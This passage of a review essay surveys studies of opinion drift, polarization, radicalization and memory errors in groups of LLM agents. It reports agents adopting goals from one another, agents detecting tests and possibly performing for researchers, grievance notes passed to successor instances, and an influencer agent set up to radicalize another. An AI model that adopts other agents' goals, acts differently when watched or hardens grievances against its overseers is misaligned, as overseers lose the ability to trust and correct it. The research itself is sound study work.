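Piao, Lu and colleagues (2025) reported the opposite in *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents*. They simulated 1,000 agents running on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and gave each a starting opinion on a five-point scale from left to right. About 40% began neutral. In each round, an agent wrote reasons for its opinion, chose another agent to contact, and wrote a message to persuade it. Each agent then read the messages it had received and updated its opinion.

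The share of neutral agents fell to 22.5% on support for a political party, 5.1% on banning abortion and 0.4% on gun control, as the agents formed a left camp and a right camp. The left camp was larger at first. The researchers traced this to a flaw in the model, which sometimes wrote left-leaning statements for agents meant to be neutral or right-leaning. When they instructed agents to check that their reasons, messages and new opinions were consistent, and to rewrite any that were not, the two camps were about equal in size.

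Piao and colleagues concluded that the division came from free social interaction rather than from the model's own bias. But the set-up itself encouraged division. Although the agents lacked the detailed personas of the electric-car experiment, they all started with assigned opinions. The instruction to persuade gave them a reason to defend those opinions, and the consistency check made the opinions harder to abandon. Most importantly, agents chose their own contacts and could drop them.

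An agent can become more extreme just by dropping contacts who disagree with it. Suppose an agent at +1 moves toward the average of its four contacts, who are at −1, 0, +1 and +2. Their average is 0.5, so the agent moves toward the centre. If it drops the contact at −1, the average rises to 1 and the agent stays where it is. If it also drops the neutral contact, the average rises to 1.5 and the agent becomes more extreme.

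When Piao and colleagues let agents choose their contacts, two camps formed, and between 48.5% and 88.3% of contacts eventually took place within the same camp. When they assigned random or fixed contacts instead, a single camp came to dominate. Their main score does not distinguish these outcomes well because it measures average distance from neutral. A population that moved entirely to one extreme would score as high as one that split evenly between the two extremes.

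Changing what agents read can also weaken division. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) repeated an earlier echo-chamber simulation and found that agents that saw opposing views ended up far less divided than agents that saw views similar to their own. But real Twitter users did not become more moderate when Bail and colleagues showed them opposing views. Agents may accept opposing arguments more easily than people do, which would also explain why most groups of agents converge.

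### Distrust between agents

In Nguyen's terms, these simulations created bubbles and not echo chambers, because they did not teach agents to distrust anyone. *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues, 2026) tested how distrust affects a language model. The model read six fictional records and decided which of two invented entities the records favoured. It then learned how accurate another analyst had been on twenty earlier questions, and what that analyst had concluded. The team measured how much contrary evidence the model needed to reverse its answer, before and after it learned the analyst's conclusion.

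The change went in the predicted direction in 94.7% of 550 measurements. The model generally moved toward an analyst with a good record and away from one with a bad record. Moving away from a distrusted source is also how Dana reasoned in taking a doctor's reassurance about a vaccine as evidence of danger. This reasoning can be correct. If a question has two possible answers and a source is usually wrong, the opposite of its answer is probably right. But the same response becomes harmful if the bad record is false or the distrust is based on something other than accuracy.

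In a second experiment with 712 measurements, the model usually rated a speaker as more reliable after the speaker gave an opinion the model shared, and as less reliable after one it opposed. Together, the two tendencies can form a loop in which the model distrusts speakers who disagree with it, then treats their arguments as reasons to keep its own opinion.

Caticha and colleagues simulated this loop in populations of 100 simplified mathematical agents, not language models. The populations could split into two mutually distrustful camps even without group prejudice. The researchers then gave each agent an arbitrary label, A or B, and made some agents more tolerant of messages from their own group. With enough bias, the camps followed the labels, and with very strong bias, agents trusted their own group whatever its members thought. Whether language models would do the same in large groups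 remains to be tested. The groups that converged had no record of each other's mistakes, so their members had little reason to distrust one another.

### Biases that depend on the size of the group

Groups of agents can also settle on something that no member favoured at the start. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) showed this with a naming game in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. Two agents, drawn at random from a population, each choose one of two words. They gain 100 points if they match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five games, and the game continues until nearly everyone uses the same word.

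The researchers tested four models and eleven pairs of socially charged words, such as "straight" and "gay". In some cases, playing the game strengthened a preference agents already had. In others, agents with no preference reliably settled on one of the words. In still others, the population settled on the word that individual agents had disfavoured. Agents running on Meta's Llama 3.1, for instance, individually preferred "straight", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

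Individual agents running on GPT-4o had no preference between "White" and "African", but larger groups were more likely to settle on "African". Groups of 3 did so 59.9% of the time, compared with 72.0% for groups of 10, 98.1% for groups of 100 and 100% for groups of 1,000. This happens because an agent that is neutral without a history may lean slightly toward one word once it remembers seeing a mixture of both. In a small group, a few early chance matches on the other word can outweigh that lean. In a large group the luck averages out, much as the less likely side of a slightly biased coin may come up more often in three tosses but rarely does in 10,000.

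The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A developer who tested one agent, or even twenty, could therefore miss a bias that appears in a thousand. But the agents were choosing between two words to earn points, which is very different from arguing about politics or adopting an extreme belief, and every population ran on a single model. The experiment shows that the leanings of individual agents do not always predict those of the group, but it did not test whether the same is true of opinions that agents have to defend.

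### When one agent tries to radicalize another

No one in these experiments instructed an agent to make another more extreme, but Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) did so in *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*. One agent, the target, played an ordinary American whose age, job, religion and politics came from a respondent to the 2024 General Social Survey. The researchers created 3,309 such personas. The other agent, the influencer, first found out what the target believed and then tried over 30 turns to make one of its beliefs more extreme.

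The target considered the belief either important or trivial, such as mountains being more inspiring than beaches. In the control conversations, the influencer discussed the same belief neutrally. Every five turns, the researchers asked the target how important the belief was, how it felt about supporters and opponents, and how much money and time it would give. They also asked whether it would go to war for the belief and whether it would join a protest that might turn violent, a question similar to those in Moskalenko and McCauley's radicalism scale.

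Targets became more extreme than controls on all six measures, and the effect was stronger for beliefs that already mattered to them. It also spread to a related belief that the influencer had not discussed, while the trivial belief changed little. For trivial beliefs, support for violent protest rose slightly compared with the control, and only after about ten turns. The choice of persuasive tactic made no consistent difference.

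The study's design could exaggerate these effects. The researchers told the influencer to act as someone who would spend 80 hours a week and $10,000 a month on the belief, while the neutral partner would spend nothing. If these figures came up in conversation, some targets may have adjusted their answers to match their partner's without changing any belief. The target was also asked to come up with a related belief that followed naturally from the first, so the two would be expected to move together.

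Some of the beliefs make the answers hard to interpret. One of the important ones was "Spending time outdoors improves mental and physical well-being." An agent that becomes more willing to go to war over such a belief may be playing a character in an increasingly heated scene, as the persona account would predict. In 6–8% of answers late in the conversations about important beliefs, the target dropped the role and said it was an AI.

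The main experiments also used one small model from 2024, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A partial repetition with Qwen3-8B gave similar results. Larger and newer models may resist this kind of pressure better, but Claude Opus 5 agents left their assigned side more often than GPT-4.1 agents did in the electric-car discussions. Agents that give way easily help a mixed group come together, but they could also help a single determined extremist, although Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues did not test that.

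There is some evidence that a few influential agents can shift a whole population's opinions. When Piao and colleagues added agents that sent messages to everyone, radical ones made the population more extreme and neutral ones made it 28.2% less extreme. Agents can pass on goals as well as opinions. Caticha and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which agents that OpenAI was testing on separate tasks exchanged messages and adopted goals from one another. This is closer to radicalization of action than any questionnaire result, though it involved no political cause.

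### AI agents on social networks

In experiments, researchers choose the participants and the topic. AI agents mix more freely on Moltbook, a social network where they post, comment and vote in topical forums. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) studied the site in February 2026, when about 2.6 million accounts had registered. To measure how similar posts were, the researchers turned each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.

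They first compared the earlier and later posts of every agent that had written at least ten. Most agents changed little, and the most active changed least. The changes had no common direction, and agents were as likely to move away from the average Moltbook post as toward it.

They then looked for signs of influence. If agents learned from votes, their next ten posts should resemble the popular posts among their previous ten more than the unpopular ones. The researchers found no such pattern, and shuffling the scores gave almost the same results. If agents learned from conversation, their posts should become more like a post they had commented on. The researchers compared the 20 posts before each comment with the 20 after it, and found that agents moved no closer to that post than to a random post from the same day. The most influential accounts also kept changing from day to day. When the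 researchers asked on the site which users mattered most, the replies did not agree and relied on invented references.

This is evidence against strong mutual influence, but the method could miss radicalization. Embeddings capture the subject of a post better than its stance. A post that asks people to supervise agents more closely and one that tells agents to resist supervision may have similar embeddings, so an agent could move from one position to the other and appear unchanged. Averages across a huge population can also hide large changes in a few agents, as they could for users in the Facebook experiment.

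Hashemi and Macy found more human-like behaviour in a longer record from another network, Chirper.ai. In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, they analysed 7 million posts and interactions among 32,000 agents over a year and found both social influence and homophily, the tendency to connect with similar others. Homophily can look like influence, since agents that connect because they are alike will also post alike. Li and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing each agent with its own earlier posts. The platforms also differ in age and design. According to Li and colleagues, Moltbook agents have individual memories and Chirper.ai agents do not, so memory alone does not make agents learn from each other.

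It is also unclear how far Moltbook accounts act on their own. Li and colleagues treat all participants as agents with no human in the loop, but people set up the agents and write their instructions, and could tell them what to post. An account that never changes its views may be following a fixed instruction, and an owner may have requested a sudden burst of extreme posts as a joke. Li and colleagues suggest that an agent's model or initial prompt determines how it develops on the site. To separate the agents' influence on one another from their owners' choices, researchers would need the accounts' instructions and logs as well as their public posts.

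## What memory does to an AI agent's views

The Moltbook agents had memories but changed little through contact with one another. An agent's record of its own experience may influence it more, because the agent wrote the record and often has no other account of what happened. The record can be text that builds up in the context window during a long session, or notes the agent saves for later sessions.

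### Rejected work and faith in the system

The closest test of grievance in AI agents is the overwork experiment that Hall and Nguyen ran with Alex Imas in 2026 on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They told each agent it was "Worker C" on a four-person team and had it summarize a technical document under strict rules. They varied four conditions across 3,680 sessions.

| Condition | Versions |
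|---|---|
| Work | Manager accepts it quickly with clear feedback; or rejects adequate work for five or six rounds without explanation |
| Pay | Equal; unequal by performance; unequal by coin flip; more for a system that a human operates |
| Manager | Respectful; or curt and hierarchical |
| Stakes | No mention of consequences; or a warning that low performers might be "shut down and replaced" |

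The researchers tested all 32 combinations, or 115 sessions each if they divided the sessions evenly. Afterwards, each agent rated political statements from 1 to 7 and wrote tweets and opinion pieces about its experience.

Agents whose manager kept rejecting their work expressed less faith in the system. Their average answers differed from the other agents' by 2% to 5% of the scale, or roughly 0.1 to 0.3 points. The largest change was on the statement "Society needs radical restructuring". Of the three models, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 also became more favourable to redistribution and unions, more critical of inequality, and more inclined to think that AI companies owe their models fair treatment. It had started out as the least progressive, so it had the most room to move in that direction.

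Sonnet's drop in faith has a d of −0.6, between medium and large by Cohen's convention, though the drop was only a fraction of a point. Cohen's d divides the change by the standard deviation of the answers, so if Sonnet moved by 0.3 points, the standard deviation was about 0.5 points (0.3 / 0.6). Copies of one model answer a questionnaire much more alike than people do, so a small shift produces a large d. The change in points better shows how far the agents' views moved, and by that measure none came close to an extreme position.

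The pay conditions were a fair test of relative deprivation, since some agents learned that a coin flip had decided who got more. But neither pay nor the manager's manner made a big difference. The credits may have been too abstract to matter because they bought nothing. Rejection without explanation is closer to the procedural injustice on the first floor of Moghaddam's staircase.

But the experiment does not isolate the effect of unfairness, because agents whose manager kept rejecting their work also had longer sessions, did more repetitive work and received no useful feedback. A better comparison would include agents who went through six rounds and got a clear reason for each rejection.

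In a follow-up of 320 sessions, the researchers asked agents to write a short note for a future instance of themselves working in a different setting. The notes rarely mentioned politics but almost always described the working conditions. New agents then read the notes and did the easy version of the job. When the notes came from agents that had done the grinding version, the readers' views shifted, on average, in the same direction as the writers' had.

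Hall and Nguyen call this follow-up preliminary because it was small. It also covered only one handover, so it cannot show whether a complaint would grow, fade or level off over many sessions. The instructions asked for the most important things the agent had "noticed, learned, or realized", which invites reflection on how the work felt. An agent asked only for useful tips might pass on fewer complaints. The notes did not necessarily encourage resistance. The Gemini 3 Pro agent that told its successor to remember having no voice also advised it to look for a way to appeal and, if there was none, to "simply execute the task as given".

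The researchers concede that the agents may have been role-playing, and they report clear signs in the agents' writing that some knew they were in a study. An agent could easily guess this, since it has adequate work rejected six times and then has to answer questions about unions. In *Things Are Getting Stranger*, Free Systems' field notes from April 2026, members of Hall's research network report that agents in their other experiments sometimes detect tests too. One member was comparing models that expect their reasoning to be published and reviewed with models given no such warning. The same comparison would help show how much of the overwork result was a performance for the researchers.

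The experiment measured attitudes, not actions. Hall and Nguyen planned to test whether aggrieved agents also shirk or sabotage their work, but neither that study nor an independent replication of the first seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Newer versions have since replaced all three models.

### Text that builds up within a session

If long sessions change views by themselves, session length could explain part of the overwork result. Experiments that Geng and colleagues published in November 2025 give some reason to think they do. One model tried to persuade another for two to ten rounds. The stated views of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 changed in the first few rounds and then levelled off, but the actions they chose kept changing as the conversation grew longer.

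This looks like the order in many stage models of radicalization, where opinions change before actions. But it does not show that the new opinions caused the new choices, because the persuader kept adding text throughout. The persuasion technique also made little difference to what models did. GPT-5 changed its choice of action in 40.0% to 43.9% of cases across five techniques, while its stated views depended more on the technique. Choices may therefore respond more to the amount of conversation than to its content.

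Reading alone also shifted the models' views, usually toward the politics of the text. The shifts were larger after conservative works than after progressive ones. Geng and colleagues attribute this to the models' mostly progressive initial answers, which left more room to move in a conservative direction.

The team then tested whether the models were responding to specific arguments. For each survey topic, such as gun control, they replaced the sentences in the text closest to it in meaning with a placeholder. Grok 4 had changed its stated view in 90% of the selected cases after reading conservative works, and it still did so in 90% of them when the 200 most relevant sentences were missing. If the persuasive-arguments explanation of group polarization applied here, removing the arguments should have weakened the effect. The persona account fits better, since a long conservative text might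 lead the model to take on a conservative character who has opinions on everything.

The test has two weaknesses, though. An 80,000-word text contains about 4,000 sentences, and the researchers removed only about 5% of them. Their method also finds sentences on the same subject, so it could miss an argument about personal freedom that bears on gun control without mentioning it.

All these shifts appeared while the text was still in the context window. Once the context is cleared, the agent keeps only what it has written down.

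### How notes entrench errors

A note is much shorter than the session it describes, so an agent has to choose what to keep and how to word it. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, checked 400 notes from two memory systems against the original conversations. About a fifth contained something the conversation did not support, even after a search for evidence beyond the passages the note cited. One user hoped to set up a sports academy, but the note recorded that she was actively building it.

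Rewriting made such errors more common. Liu and Zhao followed notes by two models through repeated rounds of rewriting and counted how often a plan or guess had changed status, for instance from hoped-for to done. By the fourth round, the rate had risen from 15.8% to 78.1% for Gemma 4 and from 12.0% to 92.6% for Qwen3. Liu and Zhao do not attribute the whole increase to rewriting, because the selection of notes and some settings also differed between rounds. The same process could easily harden a grievance, for example by changing "The manager may not have read my summary" to "The manager did not read my summary."

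An agent's notes can also turn a chance failure into a rule. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested this on 11 models in October 2026. In each of 256 invented tasks, an agent could use either of two tools. A log showed that one tool had succeeded in 80% to 93% of its past runs and the other in 50% to 70%. The model read a script of a previous run in which the better tool had failed by chance, and wrote a lesson from it. A new session of the same model then read the log, the result of that run and the lesson, and chose a tool.

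One more failure should hardly matter for a tool that has worked in 211 of 240 runs, since it lowers the success rate only from 87.9% to 87.6%. Yet with a lesson about the failure in memory, the models chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note took its place. With the lesson, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool in 39.1% of cases, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. One of Opus's lessons described the failure as "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)".

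Some of these choices were defensible, because a recent failure can mean that a tool is currently broken. In half the tasks, the log ruled this out with a note that failures were independent one-off events. The lesson raised the rate by only about 4 percentage points in those tasks, compared with 18 points in the other half. So most of the effect came from cases where the agent had some reason to doubt the better tool, and the lesson seems to have led it to decide against that tool. The study tested one lesson that an agent reads once, not the longer, self-reinforcing loop that Liao and colleagues describe.

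Other errors come from the user. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, gave sixteen models, including GPT-6 Sol, 1,600 two-part tasks in each of two agent frameworks. In one task, a user insisted that people should never throw belongings away and should catalogue and keep everything. The agent saved this method to its profile of the user. In a new chat, the user asked for a decluttering guide for a client without mentioning this opinion, and the agent told the client to catalogue every item.

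When the agent had saved the user's claim, later answers relied on it in 68.1% of runs, compared with 35.6% when it had not. The latest model in each of four families relied on such claims less often, but saving still made a large difference (40.8% compared with 16.8%). In 38.8% of the runs that the researchers examined, the agent saved the claim with more authority than the user had given it, usually by recording an opinion as a fact, a fixed preference or a standing procedure.

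This comparison may overstate the effect of saving, because the agents chose what to save, and an agent that finds a claim convincing is more likely both to save it and to repeat it. Instructing agents not to save gives a rough check. In the Hermes-Agent framework, a strong instruction reduced the share of runs in which MiniMax-M3 saved claims from 22.8% to 14.2%, and its reliance on the claims fell from 35.3% to 29.3%. I estimate from these figures that saving fewer notes would have lowered reliance by about 2 points, not 6. The instruction may also have made the remaining notes more cautious, or made the model warier of the claim in general.

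Agents also apply notes to unrelated tasks. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, by giving them notes about a user's private life and then a professional task. For example, a note that the user skims novels could lead an agent to choose a "quick" check instead of a thorough one before changing a company's product catalogue. With notes that showed such a trait, 38% to 83% of the critical settings moved to a worse value, compared with 5% to 12% with neutral notes. These figures are worst cases, because the researchers refined each scenario over several attempts to produce as much drift as possible. Part of the effect came from words that the notes and the tools had in common. When the researchers used notes without that overlap, the effect fell to 85% of its original size in Gemini 3.1 Pro and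 41% in GPT-5.4.

In that study the researchers wrote the notes, but agents also overgeneralize in notes they write themselves. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, November 2026) tested five models with a user who mentioned in an unrelated chat that they got anxious and were hopeless with numbers and forms. The models recorded this in 78% to 100% of cases, often as a general trait. GPT-6 Luna wrote that the user "gets anxious easily and finds numbers and forms difficult". In four of the five models, later answers on other subjects left out safety warnings or other critical facts more often, by 5 to 14 percentage points. Some of that increase came from having any earlier chat. Compared with the same chat without the remark, only DeepSeek V4 Pro showed a clear increase, of 8 points. An agent that turned "this manager was unfair" into "managers are unfair" would be making the same kind of mistake.

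Finally, a change in behaviour can outlast its cause. In the experiment described earlier, about two thirds of an agent's shift toward hasty decisions remained after Tallam restored its original self-description. In a second test in April 2026, on GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, Tallam measured how far the answers moved from the original ones in wording and meaning. After the restoration, the difference in meaning was still about 80% as large as before.

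This second result is weaker than it looks because the agents did not write the notes. Tallam prepared 50 short technical questions and answers in advance and would have supplied the same ones whatever the temporary self-description, so the description could not have affected them. The remaining difference may come only from adding these notes, which would also explain why GPT-4o mini's answers were only about a third as long as the originals. Tallam acknowledges that the test cannot separate a lasting change from the effect of a different context. The overwork follow-up is better evidence that drift can outlast its cause, because the agents in it wrote their own notes.

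### Defending past acts or trusting stored text

People on the slippery slope justify what they have already done, and members of an echo chamber dismiss outsiders. An agent's views could drift without either process if the agent takes its notes to be true. Checking whether the notes recorded the agent's own actions, and whether the agent could see evidence against the notes, helps distinguish these three causes.

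| What the notes contained | The agent's own acts? | Contrary evidence in view? |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints about rejected work | Mostly how others treated it | Partly, since the new job went smoothly |
| Plans rewritten as facts | No | Often not, once the conversation is gone |
| Lessons from a chance failure | Yes, from a script | Yes, the full log |
| A user's claims | Seldom | Only the model's general knowledge |
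| A user's tastes | No | Yes, the needs of the task |

Only Nakayashiki's experiment could readily have shown self-justification, and the results go against it. An agent that defended its past choices would stick with the worse tool after a lucky success. The models almost never did, choosing it in 0.4% of cases with the lesson and 0.3% with an irrelevant note. When the better tool failed by chance, some models abandoned it, which is the opposite of self-justification. Nakayashiki also cites a 2025 study by Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues in which models gave too much weight to advice that contradicted their own earlier answers.

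This is limited evidence against the slippery slope in agents. The models read about a choice in a script rather than making it themselves, and picking an unreliable tool involves no harm that an agent would need to excuse. None of these studies included a harmful act like Lena's breaking the window.

One result from Mao and colleagues resembles the way granting a small favour makes people readier to grant a larger one. When an agent agreed to remember or apply a user's claim, its later answers relied on that claim in 69.5% of runs, compared with 21.6% when it had challenged the claim. But the agent giving the later answers could not see that it had agreed, and had at most a note. The difference could also arise because a model that accepts a user's claim in one chat is likely to do so in the next.

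The evidence for an echo chamber is no stronger, because none of these notes led the agent to distrust anyone. The agents also still responded to correction. When a user spent two turns asking MiniMax-M3 to correct or delete what it had saved, its reliance on the claim fell from 35.3% to 29.9%, even though about three quarters of the saved claims were still in its notes. Someone in an echo chamber would probably discount such a request. An agent that sees only what an earlier session saved is at most in a bubble. Nakayashiki's agents were not even in a bubble, since they had the full log in front of them and sometimes followed the lesson anyway.

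The closest thing to an echo chamber is the note in which a Gemini 3 Pro agent told its successor to expect systems that enforce rules arbitrarily. A warning like that could make a fair manager's explanation look like another excuse, as a friend's warning about doctors did for Dana. Hall and Nguyen did not test this, because the agents who read the notes then did easy work and never had to decide whether to believe a manager.

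If agents mainly trust their own text, changing how they write and use it should help, and it often does. In the luck experiment, using the same instruction after successes and failures, and allowing the answer that nothing needed to change, cut the rate of choosing the worse tool from 11.6% to 3.1%. In Cahyono's study, four of the five models restored more of the missing information when they first listed what the user needed to know and only then looked at the user's profile. But the new instruction in the luck experiment made little difference for Mistral Large 4, which chose the worse tool after a chance failure in 15.2% of cases, compared with 16.9% under the original instruction.
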